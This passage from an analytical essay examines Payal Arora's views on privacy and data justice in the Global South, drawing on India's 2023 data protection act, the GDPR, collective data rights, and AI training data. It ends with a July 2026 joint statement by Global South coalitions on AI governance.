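The resulting law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, gave them much less than they had asked for. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds such as security and public order. The government also appoints the members of the board that hears complaints. IT for Change's *Data Act Ignores Citizen Rights* objects that the Act ignored the committee's advice on sending data abroad, which included keeping a copy in India and restricting transfers of the most critical data. The government issued the rules that put the Act into operation only in November 2025, giving organisations eighteen months to comply with most of their duties.

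The Act also amended India's Right to Information Act, which activists use to obtain government records. Officials could already withhold personal information, but the old clause required them to release it when the public interest justified doing so. The amendment removes that test from the clause, so activists have to rely on a more general public interest provision. A villager who suspects a shopkeeper of inventing ration customers needs to see the customers' names, which are personal information. A data protection law can therefore help an official hide corruption, which illustrates Arora's worry about activists better than anything in the GDPR does.

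India's parliament wrote these provisions itself, so it is hard to blame the EU for them. The Act relies more heavily on consent than the GDPR does, because it allows only a list of specified uses without consent and has no equivalent of the GDPR's general ground of legitimate interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes China's 2021 law as centred on consent too. Two of the largest states outside the West have thus chosen to rely on the individual consent model that Arora associates with Europe.

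Indian scholars have also applied the colonial comparison to their own government. In *India as a Post-Colonial Digital Developmental State* (2025), Pallavi Arora (a different scholar from Payal Arora) and Manohar argue that state surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns add to the control that foreign technology companies already have over Indians. Payal Arora made a similar point about Southern states in 2018. Moving power from the EU to the Indian government helps only if that government is more willing to protect people, and on state surveillance the Act suggests that it is not.

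### Individual and collective rights

Bangladesh's law assumes that the person whose data an organisation collects also controls the phone and the account. Saha and colleagues point out that many people get help from a relative, a shopkeeper or the owner of an internet café, who may fill in the form and keep the password. They call these helpers "human bridges", and the law has no category for them. If a shopkeeper ticks the consent box for a customer who can't read it, the company can show a record of consent, but the customer may never know what she agreed to. This is the strongest form of Arora's point about digital literacy, and it applies to rights of access and correction as much as to consent.

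Some harms have no individual victim whom the law would recognise. I-CONnect's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* describes a predictive policing system in Delhi that mapped emergency calls and crime. The police sent more officers to neighbourhoods marked as "hotspots", and the extra policing helped to keep those areas marked. Marginalised communities were harmed most. This could happen without any personal data, so a resident would have had nothing to request under a right of access. The GDPR would also have been of little use, since it covers only personal data and leaves policing to a separate EU law.

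But people can also use individual rights together. More than 4,000 people asked SCHUFA, Germany's biggest private credit bureau, for copies of their data and gave the responses to a project to work out how SCHUFA calculated credit scores. In Britain, four Uber drivers sued the company for failing to hand over their location records and the total time they had spent on the platform. They wanted to calculate their hourly pay and show what Uber owed them. One of the drivers, James Farrar, then founded an organisation to pool such data so that workers could bargain collectively.

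The Engine Room, which collected these cases, acknowledges that its research mostly covered Europe. It also interviewed sceptics, including Ken Montenegro, a lawyer who supports social movements, who said that the GDPR turns a chance to build popular power into "a compliance fight" run by lawyers. His warning is fair, but the drivers needed their records before they could fight over wages. Changes in the law could also weaken the method. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber could argue that a driver trying to work out his pay is doing this.

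Yang and Yan reply differently to critics of the GDPR's individualism, arguing that the law already works partly like traffic regulation, which doesn't depend on each pedestrian negotiating with each driver. Even if nobody complains, an organisation has to limit what it uses data for and how long it keeps it, assess serious risks in advance, and report many breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. These duties suit people who share phones or can't read a privacy notice much better than consent does. However, they depend on a regulator or court to enforce them. The Kenyan court did so, but Bangladesh's new authority may not.

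Arora's position on collective rights is hard to determine. In 2018 she wrote that a decolonial approach "resists framing of collectively held privacy values" and should focus on what people are free and able to do. She also warned that scholars who seek justice for disadvantaged groups may "freeze" those groups' identities. A year later she called for a shift from individual to collective rights. But in the 2018 article she had also advised scholars not to discount individual privacy in favour of group privacy, or the reverse, so she may have changed only her emphasis.

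The two positions are compatible if a collective right does not require shared values. Uber drivers may disagree about almost everything about privacy and still want a union to obtain their pay records. They join the union for a purpose and can leave it. Collective rights work less well for groups that people are born into. A right held by Dalits as a group would require someone to decide who counts as a Dalit, and perhaps to keep a list, which is how some of the abuses Arora describes began. Families would be harder still, because if a household held the rights over a shared phone, the relatives who already read a young woman's messages would probably exercise them.

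Collective rights are most convincing as an addition to individual ones. A drivers' union could demand records on behalf of its members, while each driver kept the right to see his own file and to refuse to share it. The GDPR already allows something similar, because a person can authorise a non-profit group to complain on his behalf. It offers much less to the residents of an area that the Delhi police have mapped as a hotspot, who did not choose to be grouped together and may not know that they have been. They would need a say in how the police use the map, which is a matter of policing as much as data protection.

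### Publicity and everyday resistance

Activists often need people to see them. Someone who films a police beating wants the video to spread, and she may want her name on it so that others believe her. She still needs protection. For example, she may not want the police to match her face against an identity database.

The GDPR fits Arora's point about publicity better than India's Act does. The GDPR covers personal data even after someone has made it public, as Yang and Yan note. India's Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, according to *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026), which compares several countries' laws. An Indian activist who posts her name and photograph could therefore lose the Act's protection for both, even if she did not expect a company to collect them. A law consistent with Arora's point would not treat posting something as permission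 for any later use of it.

Arora's interest in everyday creativity fits the evidence from South Asia. The woman who disguised her video history and the vendor's son who withheld his Aadhaar details both resisted surveillance without help from a lawyer or regulator, and a study limited to organised campaigns would have missed them.

These tactics work best when people know who is watching and what that person can see. They are of little use to a labourer who can't collect his rations unless the shop's scanner recognises him.

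## What the argument implies for AI and the data it uses

Arora's two articles are about data and surveillance, not how to govern AI. She wrote them before companies began training chatbots and image generators on ordinary people's speech, pictures and writing at today's scale, so applying them to AI takes some inference. Arora has since written about AI directly, in a more hopeful tone.

### Creative data justice

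In *Creative data justice* (2024), Arora starts from the fact that most internet users now live in the Global South, which makes their data important to the future of AI. She wants to broaden who counts as creative and to rethink creative labour, rights and learning together. She proposes that fair value should draw on indigenous systems of care to counterbalance efficiency and utility.

This complaint is different from the one Arora made about privacy. A weaver who sells her cloth in a public market may lose no privacy when a company feeds pictures of it into an image generator, but she can still object that the company profits from her patterns without crediting her. Data protection law offers her very little unless the pictures identify her.

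Arora's examples show people using AI creatively. In *'Fear is a privilege'* (2025), she told Abdelsattar about Indigenous artists in Ecuador who add new images to datasets to counter stereotypes, and about single mothers in the Philippines who make short AI films while their children sleep. She describes each example in one sentence, and neither involves a company paying or crediting anyone for data. *Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a project closer to her proposal, in which participants jointly fine-tuned (further trained) existing models. The results suited their cultures better, but the participants still relied on commercial models whose original training data they could not inspect.

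Arora also told Abdelsattar that data is "currency" and that the Global South should protect it "like gold". This is surprising because in 2018 she objected to treating privacy as a currency. She also praised the fashion industry in the Abdelsattar interview for thriving without copyright. These views are compatible if a community shares its designs freely with its neighbours and charges a multinational for them, but someone would have to decide who pays.

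In *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), Arora offers a possible answer. She says that women's collectives and feminist activists can teach us about "shared digital provenance and value", where provenance is the record of where something came from. On the Global Development Institute's podcast, she linked the idea to Ubuntu, an African philosophy that she summarised as "I am because we are", and said that in some indigenous traditions ownership matters less in deciding what is fair.

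This is more a principle than a plan, but others have built tools that could serve it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) cites labels that attach an Indigenous community's permissions to its data and stay attached when the data is shared, and CC Signals, a 2025 Creative Commons scheme that lets people ask AI developers to credit their sources or release the resulting model openly. CC Signals relies on a social contract instead of copyright, so much depends on developers' goodwill. Labels are also of little use after training unless someone can find out which data the developer used.

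### An example: recording a village's speech

This hypothetical example is not Arora's. A firm wants to build a voice assistant for a dialect of northern India. It pays 300 villagers 500 rupees each to talk for an hour, and each signs a consent form.

Under a law like the GDPR, the firm must tell each speaker what the recording is for, and she can later withdraw her consent. The firm would then usually have to delete the recording. But the model has already learned from it, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

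The consent form does not cover people who are mentioned or overheard in the recording but never agreed to it. One woman mentions her neighbour's miscarriage, and a brother-in-law argues about a debt in the background. If the recording identifies the neighbour or the brother-in-law, they have rights over it too, but they are unlikely to find out that it exists.

A villager who sees the danger of group profiling also cannot prevent it by refusing to be recorded, because the firm can record her cousin instead. A lender could use the model to guess callers' districts or castes from their accents and offer some of them worse terms. This would hurt villagers who refused to take part as much as those who agreed.

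She also has almost no power to bargain, because the model would work about as well with 299 speakers. If all 300 held out together, they could ask for a share of the revenue, but the sums might be small. If the assistant earned 10 million rupees a year and the speakers received 5 percent, each would get about 1,667 rupees. With 10,000 speakers, each would get 50 rupees. The speakers might value conditions on use more than the money. For example, they could forbid the firm to sort callers by caste, or insist on free use of the assistant.

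Simply refusing also has a downside. In *How 'AI for Good' is Bad for Product Design* (2024), Arora argues that absence from digital data harms people who are already marginalized. If no firm ever records the dialect, a farmer who can't read will have no voice assistant that understands him. A collective right should therefore help the villagers negotiate good terms as well as refuse.

It is harder to say who should hold the right. A cooperative of the 300 speakers is the obvious candidate, since its members would have joined for this purpose. But perhaps a million other people speak the dialect, and the firm could go to the next village and pay less. The village council represents more people, but if one caste controls it, the council could sell everyone's speech and keep the proceeds. The state could bargain hardest with a multinational, but its police might want the model to identify voices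 on tapped calls. *The politics of data justice* (2025) points out that scholars have said little about how participatory schemes would work under authoritarian governments, where officials could easily choose the "community representatives" themselves.

As with the drivers' union, the cooperative could negotiate pay and access while each speaker kept the right to refuse. A ban on profiling by caste should be part of ordinary law, because it has to protect people who never joined the cooperative.

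### Surveillance of care

Arora uses the phrase "surveillance of care", the title of a chapter in her 2024 book, for monitoring that people use to protect and support one another. In *Geography of digital hope*, Arora and He (2025) contrast it with "surveillance capitalism", which means making money by tracking what people do. They accept that digital systems carry risks, but think scholars pay too little attention to how marginalised people use these systems to earn a living and look after each other.

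In one of the book's cases, women in India hesitated to drive for Uber or its Indian rival Ola because they worried about their safety and about finding toilets along the way. Sabnavis (2025) recounts in *Two sides of the digital coin*, a review of the book, that the app now shows them the nearest toilet and that tracking helps protect both driver and passenger. Arora also discusses eldercare and infectious disease control. Co-liberative Computing, in a chapter summary, also mentions women in Mexico who use WhatsApp groups to stay safe.

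The Mexican and Indian cases differ in how much control people have over who tracks them. A woman in a WhatsApp group chooses which friends know where she is, and she can leave. In 2018, Arora recommended studying this kind of selective visibility. A driver can't switch off Uber's tracking and keep working, and Uber can use the same records to manage her. British drivers had to sue Uber to see such records.

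The cases show that some people welcome tracking, but not that it made women safer. Testing that would require comparing attacks on drivers with and without tracking. Arora defends her reliance on stories by saying that fieldwork explains the behaviour that numbers record. She told the Global Development Institute that the Indian telecom company Jio later found that its customers mainly used data for astrology, Bollywood, cricket and devotion, which supported what she had said about leisure a decade earlier. That is a good answer about leisure, and her claim about safety could be tested in the same way if ride-hailing companies released their figures.

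Some of the best evidence against the idea comes from Arora's own work. In *Defining FemWork for Labour Futures*, Arora, Raman and König (2023) warn that employers have used wellness programmes to collect large amounts of data on workers, and observe that families in patriarchal societies closely watch what women do online. They advise treating the family as the user and winning its cooperation, so that a woman can get online for work and gradually find more freedom there. This may be realistic, but if an app wins a husband's approval by showing him where his wife is, it also gives him another way to control her.

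Real care work can also involve control. In the north Indian state of Haryana, village health workers have to keep their records on phones. According to Data & Society's *From Care Labor to Data Labor*, a young woman there can face harassment for "loose morals" merely for having a phone, and walking around to find a signal exposes her to more. BehanBox describes how a government nutrition app turned a woman who looked after pregnant women and small children into a data collector for the state.

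Adil studied a gated community in Noida, near Delhi, where residents paid for technology to watch domestic workers from oppressed castes. Adil argues that both fear and care helped the residents see themselves as "like-minded insiders" and the workers as criminals. The residents may well have cared about one another, but this did not benefit the workers. Nikita Sonavane and Ameya Bokil, of India's Criminal Justice and Accountability Project, go further. In the Internet Democracy Project's *Lived experiences of surveillance at the margins during COVID-19 in India*, they say that surveillance "seems antithetical to the idea of care in itself". This is persuasive for policing, which they were discussing, but it seems too strong for a group of friends in Mexico who share their locations.

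Arora's current work with Google suggests a more careful version of her idea. She told the Global Development Institute that she is helping the company improve how it handles AI-generated sexual images published without consent. Victims often report these through a women's organisation, whose staff then struggle with the online forms. But she says most intimate images are consensual, such as the ones Bangladeshi men working in the Gulf exchange with their wives at home. A system that treated all intimate images as dangerous would intrude on these couples. She also dislikes the standard advice that women should lock their profiles, because a woman who sells saris online needs strangers to find her. A process that begins with a victim's complaint can protect her without monitoring everyone else.

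### Hope and the risk of harm

In *The privilege of pessimism* (2025), Arora accepts that digital technology brings risks of surveillance and control. She argues that it also gives young people in the Global South a little more freedom, and that despairing of it is a privilege only people with comfortable lives have. On the podcast she asked what it would mean to lecture an Afghan woman about her privacy when she can't go to school or work.

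It is reasonable for that woman to accept Google's data collection in exchange for an education. But she has more reason than most people to want privacy from her own government, and she depends on Google to keep her records from it. The same is true of the gay Ugandans Arora described to Siebert in *3 Questions on what a positive digital future could look like*, who find companionship online despite a harsh new law. Their messages could become evidence against them. Arora's Iranian example is better because activists there get their message out without having to photograph real women. They circulate deepfakes (realistic AI-made images) of women kissing in public without hijabs.

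The AI researcher Abeba Birhane is more sceptical, arguing in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the slogan "AI for good" hides bad data, exploitation and weak evidence. Arora dislikes the slogan too, but Birhane also asks, in the institute's *AI for Good*, whether there is sound evidence for the benefits that companies promise. Arora's hopeful stories need to meet the same test. Even Ganapathy, a sympathetic researcher who interviewed Arora for the podcast, describes digital harms as "systematically steered" to consolidate power. If that is right, clever users will not be able to overcome these harms alone.

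Arora replies that she doesn't deny that big technology companies have "way too much power". She told Abdelsattar that it was deeply unethical for Worldcoin, a project of OpenAI's Sam Altman, to offer people money for scans of their irises. But she thinks these are the only companies rich enough to refuse a government's demand to remove content, and that many Africans feel their own governments hold them back more than the companies do. To support this, she said that fewer than 14 percent of countries are liberal democracies, though she had told Siebert the year before that fewer than 7 percent were.

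A company that can defy a government can also cooperate with it, and may want to if the government is a customer. Arora's work with Google lets her see how the company deals with abuse, but also gives her a reason to stay on good terms with Google.

### Governments that claim their citizens' data

In 2019 a draft Indian policy on e-commerce compared Indians' data to a coal mine, to which foreigners have no automatic claim. In *Data as a national asset*, Mishra traces how the government has presented itself as defending the country against American technology companies, though without using the word "decolonisation". Much of the benefit would go to Indian companies. The government's economic survey of 2018–19 suggested giving private firms access to some public databases for profit. Mishra argues that this approach keeps the colonial idea of data as a resource to extract and only changes who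 extracts it.

Kovacs and Ranganathan, in *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, argue that data about people is better understood as an extension of their bodies than as a resource. They cite reports that some patients dropped out of HIV treatment after the authorities began linking patient cards to Aadhaar. Ownership of a coal mine doesn't affect whether people seek medical care. Their objection also applies to Arora's comparison of data to gold, since a government can lock up gold on everybody's behalf.

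Dutta and Mazumdar (2025), in *Our data, ourselves*, call this state-centred idea of data sovereignty "neocolonial". They studied podcasts and held roundtables with Indian academics and activists. The activists described collectives of migrant workers, people organising to make the government open about its data, and workers resisting state surveillance that Indian start-ups had helped to build. This evidence shows what activists want, but not how many other Indians agree. It also suggests a different approach from the indigenous models that Arora favours, because migrant workers, like Uber drivers, can organise around a job without sharing a culture.

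Arora has a good reply to governments that claim data on behalf of their people. She told Abdelsattar that describing AI companies' use of data from the Global South as colonialism "oversimplifies the issue", because local elites helped the colonial powers exploit people and some local elites now work with multinationals. But this reply also weakens her advice that the Global South should guard its data like gold, because governments she distrusts would often be the ones guarding it.

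### The July 2026 statement

Shortly before the United Nations held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance said in a joint statement that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". This is harsher than anything Arora now says about AI. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published the statement in full. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

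The coalitions mostly agree with Arora on data. They want strong protection for personal data, safeguards for collective privacy, and a right for communities to decide how others reuse their data. Arora, too, wanted to keep both personal and collective privacy. The coalitions also reject a single set of rules for moving data across borders.

Arora and the coalitions disagree about bans. The coalitions want a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, spyware and social scoring. Arora told Abdelsattar that policy based on fear "kills experimentation", and in 2019 she listed advantages of China's social credit plans. The coalitions follow her earlier advice to predict harm from past abuse more closely than she does, since they would not wait for new evidence before restricting systems that can pick a person out of a crowd.

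The coalitions also want a publicly funded computing facility, a "CERN for AI", so that researchers in developing countries can build their own systems. Arora thinks these countries should focus less on building AI and more on using it well. Building less would save money, but it would leave the villagers in the speech example with fewer possible buyers for their recordings. If a public laboratory also wanted the recordings, the villagers could ask the firm for better terms.

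Neither Arora nor the coalitions settle what should happen when a government and a community disagree. The Global Digital Justice Forum's earlier submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), favoured data stewardship led by communities. But the joint statement also makes "development sovereignty" a core principle for data that crosses borders. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, refers to countries' "own national data" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). India's government could cite the joint statement's sovereignty principle to keep data within its reach, and the workers who oppose its surveillance could cite the same statement's promise of collective privacy.
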